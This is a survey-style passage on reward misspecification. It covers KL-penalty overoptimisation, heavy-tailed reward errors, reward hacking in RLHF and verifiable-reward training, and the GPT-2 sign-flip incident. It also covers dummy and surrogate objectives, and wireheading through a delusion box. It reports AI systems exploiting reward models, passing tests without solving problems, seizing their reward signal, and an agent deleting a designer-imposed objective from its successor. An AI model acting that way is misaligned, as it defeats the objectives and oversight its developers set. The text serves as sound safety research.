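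They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

- Best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. If, for illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward under best-of-n peaks at 1 after 4 nats, returns to zero at 16 nats and becomes negative beyond that. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

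One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the true reward. Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the true reward. The true score for this riddle recovered with still more answers to choose from. The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts do not follow them closely.

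Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation against them did less damage. More labels helped too, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

At any given KL divergence, runs with and without the penalty had about the same true reward, but the penalised runs had a higher proxy score. The penalty only made training settle sooner, much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues therefore set λ to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings.

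Later experiments seem to disagree about whether the penalty helps. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) took its reward from a language-model judge, tried penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and found similar reward hacking at every weight when a stronger judge graded the results. The 2025 result is compatible with Gao and colleagues', because a penalty that works only by halting the policy near its peak will still outperform a run that goes far past the peak. The 2026 result is more troubling. The policy may have been able to fool the judge that supplied its reward without moving far, in which case no weight in the range would have stopped it.

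Results depend on the path of training as well as the objective. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared two ways of loosening the penalty over time. One replaced the reference policy with the current policy at intervals. The other kept the original reference and divided λ by 2, then 3, and so on. The two have the same theoretical optimum at every stage, because each reset multiplies the probabilities by exp(R/λ) once more, but the resets gave better results in practice. The paper attributes this to the fresh reference, which holds the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved good, whereas a smaller λ does not.

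#### How much movement the data can support

The curves of 2022 left open how the KL budget should depend on the amount of preference data. Similar curves had also turned up outside reward-model training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have now derived a limit on the gain in true reward from M comparisons and a budget of K nats:

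gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, and p is the fraction of all answers that are candidates for a given prompt. The reasoning treats training as a selection problem. The best of N draws from a bell curve is roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average, and M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers.

If there are 300,000 comparisons and one answer in a thousand is a candidate for any given prompt, the logarithm is 6.4, so the gain cannot exceed about 3.6σ. A budget above 6.4 nats cannot raise that limit and only gives the policy more room to exploit mistakes in the reward model. Ten times as much data would justify only about 2.3 more nats.

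Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape using a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. They report that the shape explains 97% to 99% of the variation. Both this study and the 2022 experiments used a model in place of a human, so neither measures the errors that arise when people's labels fail to reflect what they want.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

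A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small change in expected reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the proxy reward into true reward plus an error and show that the outcome depends heavily on how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

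The policy almost always behaves like the reference, but with probability 10/t it gives an answer that scores above t. This adds roughly 10 points or more to the average score. The table compares the penalty for this policy when the reference policy's scores follow a power law, in which one in t² answers scores above t, and when they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, bell curve |
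|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | about 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | about 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | about 5,000,000 |

The penalty for an answer is the logarithm of its rarity, multiplied by how often the policy gives it. Under the power law, the logarithm grows so slowly with the score that the policy can nearly always lower the penalty, for the same average gain, by choosing an answer with twice the score and giving it half as often. Under the bell curve, extreme scores are so rare that this strategy doesn't work, and the way to raise the average score by 10 points with the smallest penalty is to shift the whole distribution, which incurs a penalty of 50 nats.

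If the extreme scores come from error, they don't benefit the person. In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference 99.999% of the time, so its true reward is almost unchanged as long as true reward is not itself heavy-tailed. The formula for p\* fails here too, because Z is infinite at every λ, and the penalised objective has no maximum.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if true reward and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best penalised policy grows without limit as λ shrinks towards zero. An identity in Gao and colleagues' paper shows why for bell curves. When true reward and error are independent and equally spread out, an answer that scores 4 points above the mean has an expected true reward 2 points above the mean, and error accounts for the other 2 points.

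Assuming that the reward model's error is independent of true reward is a strong assumption. Suppose true reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exact except on mediocre answers, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet nearly all answers with extremely high scores will be mediocre ones that the model overrated, because a large error is far more common than an equally large true reward.

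Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked like bell curves, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for strings to which the larger model would give undeservedly high rewards. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so it was useless as an exploit. They did not search all possible strings, and a heavy-tailed reward could still appear in other applications, such as trading for profit.

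These tests suggest that the catastrophic failure described in the theorem was not occurring in those models, and that heavy tails do not explain the overoptimisation reported in 2022. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is dependence between error and true reward. Even where tails are heavy, the theorem shows only that bad policies with a low penalty exist, and whether training finds one depends on how the training runs.

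Penalizing the Rényi divergence instead of the KL divergence can close the loophole. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study this measure in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Its order-2 version averages the probability ratios before taking the logarithm, so a rare answer that has become much more common dominates the result. For all three power-law policies in the table, this divergence is about 4.6 nats instead of falling towards zero. In their experiments, with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences that attack the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and true reward closer together than the KL penalty did.

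### Comparing the states a policy visits

Skalse and colleagues' definition of an unhackable proxy is so strict that hardly any proxy meets it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how designers choose proxies in practice. A traffic engineer might reward average speed because, with ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. The paper defines a correlated proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy earned. In the paper's traffic simulation, the trained cars blocked a motorway slip road, which raised average speed by keeping the motorway clear but left drivers on the slip road waiting indefinitely.

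This definition leads to a guarantee. Measure both gains over the reference policy in standard deviations of the respective reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Chi-squared (χ²) divergence is another measure of distance. It equals the average probability ratio minus 1, and the order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of 1 + χ². With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees an improvement. The formula also suggests weighting the penalty on √χ² by the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty weight.

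The distance in this formula compares the two policies' visit counts, while the usual KL penalty compares only the actions they would choose in each state. The difference matters in long tasks because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose eventually went far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a gain in true reward.

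They tested the idea in the glucose and traffic simulations, a model of pandemic restrictions, a grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and chatbot training. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
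| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Every penalty shown avoids the collapse in the second row. The penalty on visited states and actions does better than the penalty on actions in all four simulations. It recovers most of the possible gain in the glucose task but very little in the pandemic task. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, comparing visited states and actions is the same as comparing actions, because there are no later states to drift into, so the small improvement comes from χ². The two comparisons differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

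The results flatter all the penalties somewhat, because each entry uses the weight that gave the best true reward. A designer who cannot measure true reward could not choose the weight that way, and would have to estimate r from a sample of careful judgments about the reference policy's behaviour. Visit frequencies are also harder to compare than action probabilities. The researchers had to train an additional network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. And comparing visits does not by itself cure the heavy-tail problem, since Kwa and colleagues' argument applies to a KL penalty on visited states as well. (Penalties on what an agent does to the world, whatever its reference policy would have done, belong to "Penalties on side effects".)

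### Training without the penalty

Many recent methods for training models to reason at length leave out the KL term. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system of this kind, explains that the restriction is unnecessary because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to write long chains of reasoning. DAPO also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that gives +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in dropping the KL term, and *APO* (2025) reports that models learn reasoning tasks faster without it.

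The change makes sense if the penalty's main purpose was to keep the policy where a learned reward model is reliable. A rule that compares an answer with the correct one does not become unreliable as the policy moves away from the reference, and a reward between −1 and +1 has no heavy tail. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues more generally that correcting the reward is more direct, because a penalty shrinks the region in which the policy searches but leaves the wrong objective in place. For example, policies trained on the pessimistic reward model of 2025 no longer needed the penalty.

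*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) still subtracts a KL penalty towards the frozen starting model. Automatic checks can also be fooled, for instance by a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Whether a KL penalty helps against this depends on the starting model. A check that accepts both honest solutions and hacks gives them the same reward, so under p\* they keep the proportions they had in the reference policy. This helps if training would otherwise increase the share of hacks, but does harm if training would otherwise reduce it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a harmful case, in which raising the penalty's weight to 0.3 cancelled a reduction in hacking and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

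## Reversed signs and dummy objectives

The best-known case of a composite utility function with a wrong sign comes from the project that trained GPT-2 to write cheerful stories. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that the researchers accidentally reversed signs in the training objective, the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, while reorganising some of their code. The resulting model wrote fluent English that got the lowest scores it could. Because the instructions told human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when continuing innocent passages.

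The researchers were asleep during the run, so nobody stopped it, and they noticed the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker who sees a fault can pull to stop the assembly line. With a similar mechanism, the people rating the text could have halted the training themselves.

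### Which signs the bug reversed

According to both accounts, the bug flipped the signs of the reward and the KL penalty. Taken literally, this turns R − λKL into −R + λKL. A policy that maximises the second expression gains by moving away from natural language, so it should have written gibberish.

An example with invented numbers shows what each combination of signs selects. Suppose the original model can continue a story in four ways:

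| Continuation | Frequency in the original model | R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 0 |
| Cheerful | 1% | 2 |
| Explicit | 0.1% | −4 |
| Gibberish | one in a trillion | −4 |

If the penalty has its normal sign, the formula for the best penalised policy applies, with −R in place of R when the reward is reversed. If the penalty is reversed, the best policy always gives the same continuation, the one with the highest sum of its signed reward and λ times the logarithm of its rarity. With λ = 0.4, the results are:

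| Reward | KL penalty | What the best policy writes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximised | Normal | Cheerful 60%, ordinary 40% |
| Minimised | Normal | Explicit 96%, ordinary 4% |
| Maximised | Reversed | Gibberish |
| Minimised | Reversed | Gibberish |

A reversed penalty gives gibberish about 11 points for being rare, more than any difference in R can offset. Under a normal penalty, the probability of gibberish stays at about one in a billion, even when its reward is as high as that of explicit text.

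Only the second row matches what happened, so the net effect must have been to minimise the reward while the penalty kept working. This is an inference, because neither account gives the faulty code, but the following explanation fits everything OpenAI wrote. The training algorithm uses the whole of R − λKL as its reward. Reversing the sign of the whole expression gives the last row, and the researchers do say that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text. If the same bug also reversed the penalty inside the expression, the penalty changed sign twice and kept its original sign. *the true story of how gpt 2 became maximally lewd*, a video script about the incident, reaches the same conclusion and guesses that somebody deleted a single minus sign from code that the program used in two places.

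It is easy to reverse a sign by mistake. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces OpenAI's stylistic experiments, explains that the program calculates a KL term for each token and adds it to the reward model's score. The KL term therefore needs a minus sign, but the post's formula omits it. Anyone who copied the formula would reward the policy for drifting from the reference model. The reproduction closely matches OpenAI's learning curves, so the mistake is presumably in the post and not in the code.

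People can also reverse one term on purpose. In 2022, a company that makes machine-learning software for drug discovery reported that it had turned the toxicity penalty in its molecule generator into a reward. Within six hours, the program had proposed one of the most potent known chemical weapons, along with many molecules that it predicted to be deadlier. As with GPT-2, the rest of the system still worked, so the output was dangerous rather than useless.

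### Wrong rewards that still helped

Training with a faulty reward can still improve a model at the task the designer intended. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of bad reward. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

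The wrong-answer reward targeted one specific wrong answer per problem, whereas a plain sign reversal would have rewarded any wrong answer. The researchers took the model's most common answer to each training problem, kept the problems where that answer was wrong, and rewarded only answers that matched it. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem, so when none of them matched the chosen wrong answer, the model learned nothing from that problem.

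The bad rewards seem to have strengthened a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote out its reasoning as code about 65% of the time, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training raised the share of answers with code above 90%, even when the reward had nothing to do with code. Models from the Llama and OLMo families, which lacked this useful habit, mostly stayed the same or got worse under the same rewards.

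Researchers still disagree about what causes the gains. The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes them to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change the policy. Clipping can amplify already likely behaviour even when the reward carries no information. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains and attributes them to test problems that Qwen had seen in pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, cites a result that supports this view. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while a Llama model could do so for only 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also describes the training as activating memorised shortcuts. Against this, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards with training data that, according to the paper, Qwen had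 probably not seen, and found that clipped updates mainly changed how varied the model's output was.

Contamination probably explains much of the effect. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training cutoff, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

A sign error can do more harm when the reward model is better, because the reversed reward then favors bad answers more reliably. A random reward carries no information about which answers are bad, so the language model's existing tendencies determine the result. GPT-2's reward model, however, had learned from people which text they liked least, so reversing its sign gave that text the highest reward.

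### How likely an undetected reversal is

In 2020 the GPT-2 bug set off an argument on an online forum. The person who started it had thought that only a freak accident could make an AI system cause something worse than human extinction, and now wondered whether an ordinary programming error might be enough.

The main sceptical reply was that developers would see the system behaving badly and switch it off. A system that starts with no knowledge and trains on the reverse of the intended objective would most likely fail to learn anything. Even if it did learn, it would need time to learn to deceive anyone, and its behaviour would reveal the problem before then. The sceptic put the chance that such a system would kill everybody before anyone noticed at under one in a million, and did not give a lower figure mainly because they distrusted very small probabilities. They expected similar bugs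 to happen again without much effect on the world.

Other participants argued that most sign errors would not produce the worst outcome, because that would require everything else in the system to work almost perfectly. One compared sign errors to mistakes in sorting the comments on a web page. Reversing the sort order puts the worst comments at the top, but reversing the effect of an upvote puts comments that nobody has voted on at the top. Similarly, an agent with a reversed exploration bonus would probably stop trying new things.

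On the other side, a participant who had first estimated the risk at roughly one in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, lowered the estimate to about one in 30,000 after hearing the argument about switching off. This person still worried that a system might learn faster than anyone expected, that the people in charge might be negligent, or that training might not include a stage at which the system was both badly behaved and too weak to hide it. The error had already happened once at a major company, and greater care might reduce the risk only about tenfold. An extra hour of checking the code might have caught the bug, so checking seemed worthwhile even if the risk was small. The sceptic replied that someone would have to persuade other people to do the checking, and that pressing machine-learning researchers about this scenario would mostly make them think concerns about AI risk were crazy.

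These numbers are guesses, and they do not all measure the same thing. The one-in-a-million figure applies only if the reversal has already happened and the system started from a blank slate. The one-in-3,000 and one-in-30,000 figures appear to cover the whole chain of events, including the reversal.

The blank-slate assumption is the weakest part of the sceptical case today, because developers usually apply reinforcement learning to models that already know a great deal. GPT-2 was such a model. The sceptic accepted that the bug could be serious if someone inserted a programmed goal into a knowledgeable system that took it literally, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way. Current practice lies somewhere between that case and learning from a blank slate. A pretrained model is capable from the start, but its behaviour changes over many updates, so anyone monitoring it has a chance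 to notice the bug.

### A dummy objective rated worst of all

In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, examines a defence that would not depend on anyone checking for errors. He calls a risk hyperexistential if the result would be worse than an AI quickly killing everyone. An agent that maximises exactly what people value is one sign error away from minimising it. The defence is to add a dummy objective, W, under which the worst possible outcome is some pointless event, such as the creation of a piece of paper with a certain long number written on it. If a cosmic ray then flipped the sign of the agent's whole utility function, the agent would fill the universe with such pieces of paper. People would not survive this, but it would be no worse for them than an AI that made only paperclips.

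Suppose R measures what people value and the agent can bring about one of three outcomes. The last four columns show the scores with the intended signs and after each reversal.

| Outcome | R | W | R + W | −(R + W) | R − W | −R + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 0 | **10** | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| Terrible for people | −20 | 0 | −20 | 20 | −20 | **20** |
| Pointless event | 0 | −100 | −100 | **100** | **100** | −100 |

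Without the dummy objective W, reversing the sign of the utility function makes the agent choose the terrible outcome. With W, reversing the whole function makes it choose the pointless event instead. Reversing W alone has the same result, so adding W creates a new way to lose the good outcome. If the error reverses only R, W doesn't prevent the terrible outcome. The GPT-2 bug was of this last kind, since its net effect was to reverse the reward and leave the second term unchanged.

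One suggestion from the forum was to train the dummy into the reward model, so that an error in the reward model's output would reverse both terms together. This would have protected against the GPT-2 bug, but not against an error inside the reward model that affected only the part dealing with, say, pain.

The table also assumes that the agent cannot have two outcomes at once. Suppose a single piece of paper is enough for the full −100 and uses 1% of the agent's resources. The reversed agent would write it, gain 100 points, and spend the remaining 99% on harming people, for a total of 119.8. The dummy objective works only if more of it is always worse. If each 1% of resources spent on paper counts for one point, while each 1% spent on harming people counts for 0.2, the reversed agent spends everything on paper.

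### Why the agent might delete the dummy

Yudkowsky does not think the defence would work. He objects that an agent with the utility function R + W would want to remove W from any successor it built. The pointless event can happen only because W singles it out, and the agent can see this.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an error will reverse the successor's utility function. If the successor keeps W, it produces the good outcome 99% of the time and the pointless event 1% of the time. The present agent values this at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. If the successor has only R, the error leads to the terrible outcome instead, and the present agent values this at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. It therefore prefers to delete W. The designers, who care only about R, value the two successors at 9.9 and 9.7 and want W to stay. The agent acts against their wishes because they built it to value the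 pointless event at −100, while they value it at 0.

Yudkowsky then considers a repair in which the designers choose an event that nobody cares about but that would normally happen at least once. A successor without W would make no effort to prevent it, so the agent now has a reason to pass W on. In the example, if preventing the event takes almost no effort, the agent keeps W as long as the event would otherwise have more than a 0.8% chance of happening.

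The repair makes the size of the weight a problem. With a weight of −100, reducing the probability of the event by 10 percentage points is worth 10 units of R, the entire value of the good outcome. An agent that could never be certain it had prevented the event might sacrifice most of what people want just to make the event slightly less likely. Yudkowsky's condition is that an agent maximizing R + W should make only a small effort to prevent an event that is easy to prevent.

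But the designers cannot choose a small weight, because the pointless event has to score lower than any outcome under R. In the example, it must score below −20. At −25 it would still attract the reversed agent, and cutting its probability by 10 percentage points would be worth only 2.5 units of R. If the terrible outcome scored −1,000,000, the event would have to score even lower, and cutting its probability by just 0.001 percentage points would be worth as much as everything good the agent could achieve. Unless the agent can prevent the event with near certainty, the dummy therefore distorts ordinary behaviour most when the possible outcomes are worst, which is also when it is most needed.

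The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed two utility functions that do not need a repellent event. The first multiplies a utility between 0 and 1 by a trivial feature X, which the agent can set to 1 or −1. Maximising the product leads to the best world with X = 1, and minimising it leads to the same world with X = −1. The second assigns 1 to one excellent outcome, −1 to another, and 0 to everything else, so maximising and minimising both lead to an excellent outcome. Armstrong acknowledges that the second proposal depends on which gambles between worlds are available. Mediocre and terrible outcomes both score 0, so an agent that can reach the excellent outcome only with some probability has no reason to prefer a mediocre outcome to a terrible one when it fails. Multiplying by X gives no protection if the error occurs earlier, when the program works out which worlds deserve a utility near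 1.

### Leaving the worst outcomes out

Yudkowsky would prefer that an early advanced system not represent the worst outcomes at all. The system would carry out limited tasks and avoid all effects on the world except those its operators have approved. It would therefore avoid harmful effects without containing a description of the worst one. Flipping the sign of its utility function, even after removing parts of the function, would then not point it towards anything worse than extinction.

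He does not ask for the same distance from ordinary disasters, because he thinks it is impossible. Any system powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it, just as a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close to one that gives −34. In both cases, engineers can only try to prevent the error. Far fewer outcomes are worse than death, and an agent has to aim at them specifically to reach them, so designers can keep a system well away from them.

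If the system learns from examples, the people labelling them could give the same bad label to death and to everything worse. The GPT-2 case suggests that this simple precaution could help. The raters' instructions singled out explicit text for especially low ratings, so the reversed reward was highest for explicit text. If the raters had given explicit text the same low rating as dull or gloomy text, the reversed reward would not have particularly favored it.

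Two readers posted objections under the article. One pointed out that an agent with no concept of anything worse than death would be indifferent between extinction and something worse. It would also refuse to help a severely ill person who begs to die. This is a drawback, though the reader conceded that its importance depends on how often such a choice comes up. The same reader thought the agent would edit its own utility function for the same reasons people would edit it, such as to resist blackmail and hardware errors.

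The other reader doubted that a system could learn what people value without learning what they hate, because value is mostly comparative. To find out whether someone values not being in pain, the system has to compare it with being in pain. Giving all bad outcomes the same label partly answers this, because it keeps comparisons among the worst outcomes out of the training data. But Yudkowsky himself warns that a simple error might still lead a system trained this way to the full set of human values. The objection is stronger for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about suffering before anyone labels an example, so their designers can hardly keep the worst outcomes out of the model's knowledge even if they keep them out of the reward.

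### Surrogate goals against threats

A dummy objective might also protect an agent from threats. An extortionist would be interested in the agent's worst outcome, just as a reversed copy of the agent would, and Yudkowsky notes that an extortionist would threaten to write the number on pieces of paper. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* develops this use in detail. In its example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays. She therefore adopts the surrogate goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If all goes well, Bob will threaten to make the sphere instead.

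The surrogate goal is meant to reduce the harm when a threat is carried out, not to make Alice harder to extort. Suppose Alice begins with R = 10 and Bob demands 3, threatening an outcome that would leave her with R = −20. In nine cases out of ten she pays. In the tenth they misjudge each other, she refuses, and he carries out the threat. Her average R is 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 20 = 4.3. Now suppose her new utility function subtracts 30 points if Bob makes a sphere, so that she dreads the sphere as much as the original threat. She pays as often as before, and Bob collects as much. In the tenth case he makes a sphere, which does no actual harm, so her average R rises to 7.3. Her new utility still averages 4.3 because it includes the penalty for the sphere, so she has no reason to treat Bob's threats any differently.

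A dummy objective needs a different weight to protect against extortion than to protect against sign errors. A dummy that outweighs every other outcome by a wide margin protects well against a reversed sign but makes the agent an excellent target for extortion. If Alice believes there is a 20% chance that Bob will carry out his threat, she will pay up to 6 to avoid a loss of 30. If she counts the sphere as a loss of 100, she will pay up to 20, which is twice everything she has.

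Baumann wants surrogate goals to be "threatener-neutral", so that threats against Alice become neither more nor less attractive. If threats become more attractive, threateners gain resources at her expense. If they become less attractive, threateners may try to discourage such moves by harming what she originally cared about. Neutrality is hard to maintain because circumstances change; advances in mining might make platinum cheap, for instance. He therefore suggests tying the surrogate to the original goal, so that threats against both become easier or harder together.

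The surrogate also must not affect Alice's behavior when nobody is making threats. Large platinum spheres do not occur in nature, so she can normally ignore them. She could go further and care about a sphere only if somebody makes it to carry out a threat, but it is difficult to reliably tell threats from ordinary trade. Keeping the surrogate irrelevant in the absence of threats is in tension with Yudkowsky's repair, which needs an event that would happen by itself.

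Bob may also threaten both her life and the sphere to raise the stakes. Baumann thinks this is less likely if the harm grows with the size of the sphere, since Bob can then raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger one. Counting each additional sheet of paper as a further harm gave the same kind of protection against a reversed agent.

Above all, Bob has to believe that Alice has changed. After the change she has a strong reason to hide it, because anyone who learns about the sphere can threaten her with it. If Bob thinks she is bluffing, he will threaten her life as before, and she is no worse off than without the surrogate. Baumann expects this problem to be easier to solve for AI systems, because a threatener might be able to simulate the other party accurately, and designers could build in the surrogate from the start. Researchers have begun trying to give language-model agents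 surrogate goals through prompting, fine-tuning and additional code around the model. In their example, the agent has to react to a threat to burn money as it would to a threat to spend money on hurting the person it represents.

#### What the threatener knows

Baumann's follow-up work treats private information as a central obstacle. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that the two sides rarely know exactly how attractive each threat is. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) builds a quantitative model of the case in which only the threatener knows how much carrying out each threat would harm the threatener, for example through lost reputation or reactions from third parties.

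Suppose carrying out a death threat has a disutility of 5 for half of all possible threateners, who fear the police, and 1 for the other half. Alice cannot tell them apart. If making the sphere has a disutility of 3, the second half will still threaten her life, because the disutility of that is only 1 for them. Alice can deflect everyone only if making the sphere has a disutility below 1. But then the first half can carry out a threat at a disutility below 1 instead of 5, and some who would have left her alone may start threatening her. With a single surrogate, Alice can either deflect every threat or keep threats as attractive to each threatener as they were before, but not both.

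Surrogate goals become more complicated with more agents. If Alice's relatives also want her to live and each of them adopts a different surrogate, Bob can't threaten the whole family with a single sphere, so he may go back to threatening her life. If people with different goals share a surrogate, each may lose resources to threats that would otherwise have concerned only the others. Baumann proposes a mapping that gives similar goals similar surrogates, but he admits it is unclear how everyone would agree on one or why they would all stick to it.

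#### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld, who first suggested surrogate goals to Baumann, and Vincent Conitzer have studied a more general version called safe Pareto improvements. In their setting, the players of a game delegate it to representatives, such as AI systems, whose instructions they can change. A change is a safe Pareto improvement if every player is certain to do at least as well as under the original instructions, whatever the representatives would have done, so nobody has to predict how the bargaining will go.

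In the example, Alice's payment in the old game corresponds to the same payment in the new one, and the executed threat corresponds to the sphere. If Alice pays, both players do as well as before. If the outcome is the sphere, Alice does better than under the executed threat, and Bob loses nothing as long as the sphere is no worse for him than carrying out that threat. The argument assumes that representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way.

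The argument depends mostly on that assumption. If Alice's representative knows that the sphere is harmless, it has a reason to give in to Bob less often, and if Bob expects this, he will return to the old threat. Even if the representatives play both games alike, Bob may decide before the game starts whether to threaten anyone at all, and that decision may change once a failed threat has milder consequences for him. Critics have asked how often the conditions hold in practice. Defenders reply that it is easy to construct simple and somewhat plausible scenarios in which such improvements matter, even if the conditions are rare.

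#### Keeping the surrogate

Yudkowsky's objection also applies to surrogate goals. Once Alice truly dreads the sphere, she has a reason to drop that goal so that nobody can threaten it, or to protect it with another surrogate. Baumann agrees that this is a problem but does not consider it insurmountable. He suggests that Alice could commit to not changing her utility function again, for example by valuing the new function for its own sake. He concedes that it is unclear how to implement this, and that simply making further changes impossible would be a mistake if she later found a good reason for one.

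He sees a cleaner solution in updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best policy in advance and follows it, instead of choosing the best act at each moment. Such an agent never needs to add W to its utility function. If the policy that best serves R includes taking seriously any threat to make spheres, the agent will act as though it cared about spheres. It has no unwanted goal to delete, though Bob still has to believe that it will follow the policy.

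## Agents that want their reward signal and something else

The cleaning robot's reward term has so far been a count of the litter it bins. Suppose the robot instead cares about its points, which a camera awards and sends to it. It could then raise R by taking control of the signal instead of picking up litter. Researchers call this wireheading, after rats that neglected to eat because they could activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. Once the robot controls the signal, it has little further reason to act in the office unless it also wants some W.

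### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau model wireheading with a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses an action and writes a program for the box, which can turn any observation into any other. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use the box. All four are versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience and that no real computer could run. The four differ only in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future.

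The reward-seeking agent receives a number between 0 and 1 at each step and wants the total to be high. It can program the box to report 1 every time. Let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box yields an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it yields at most Pr + (1 − P), which assumes the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds, and the agent can become that sure the box exists by exploring.

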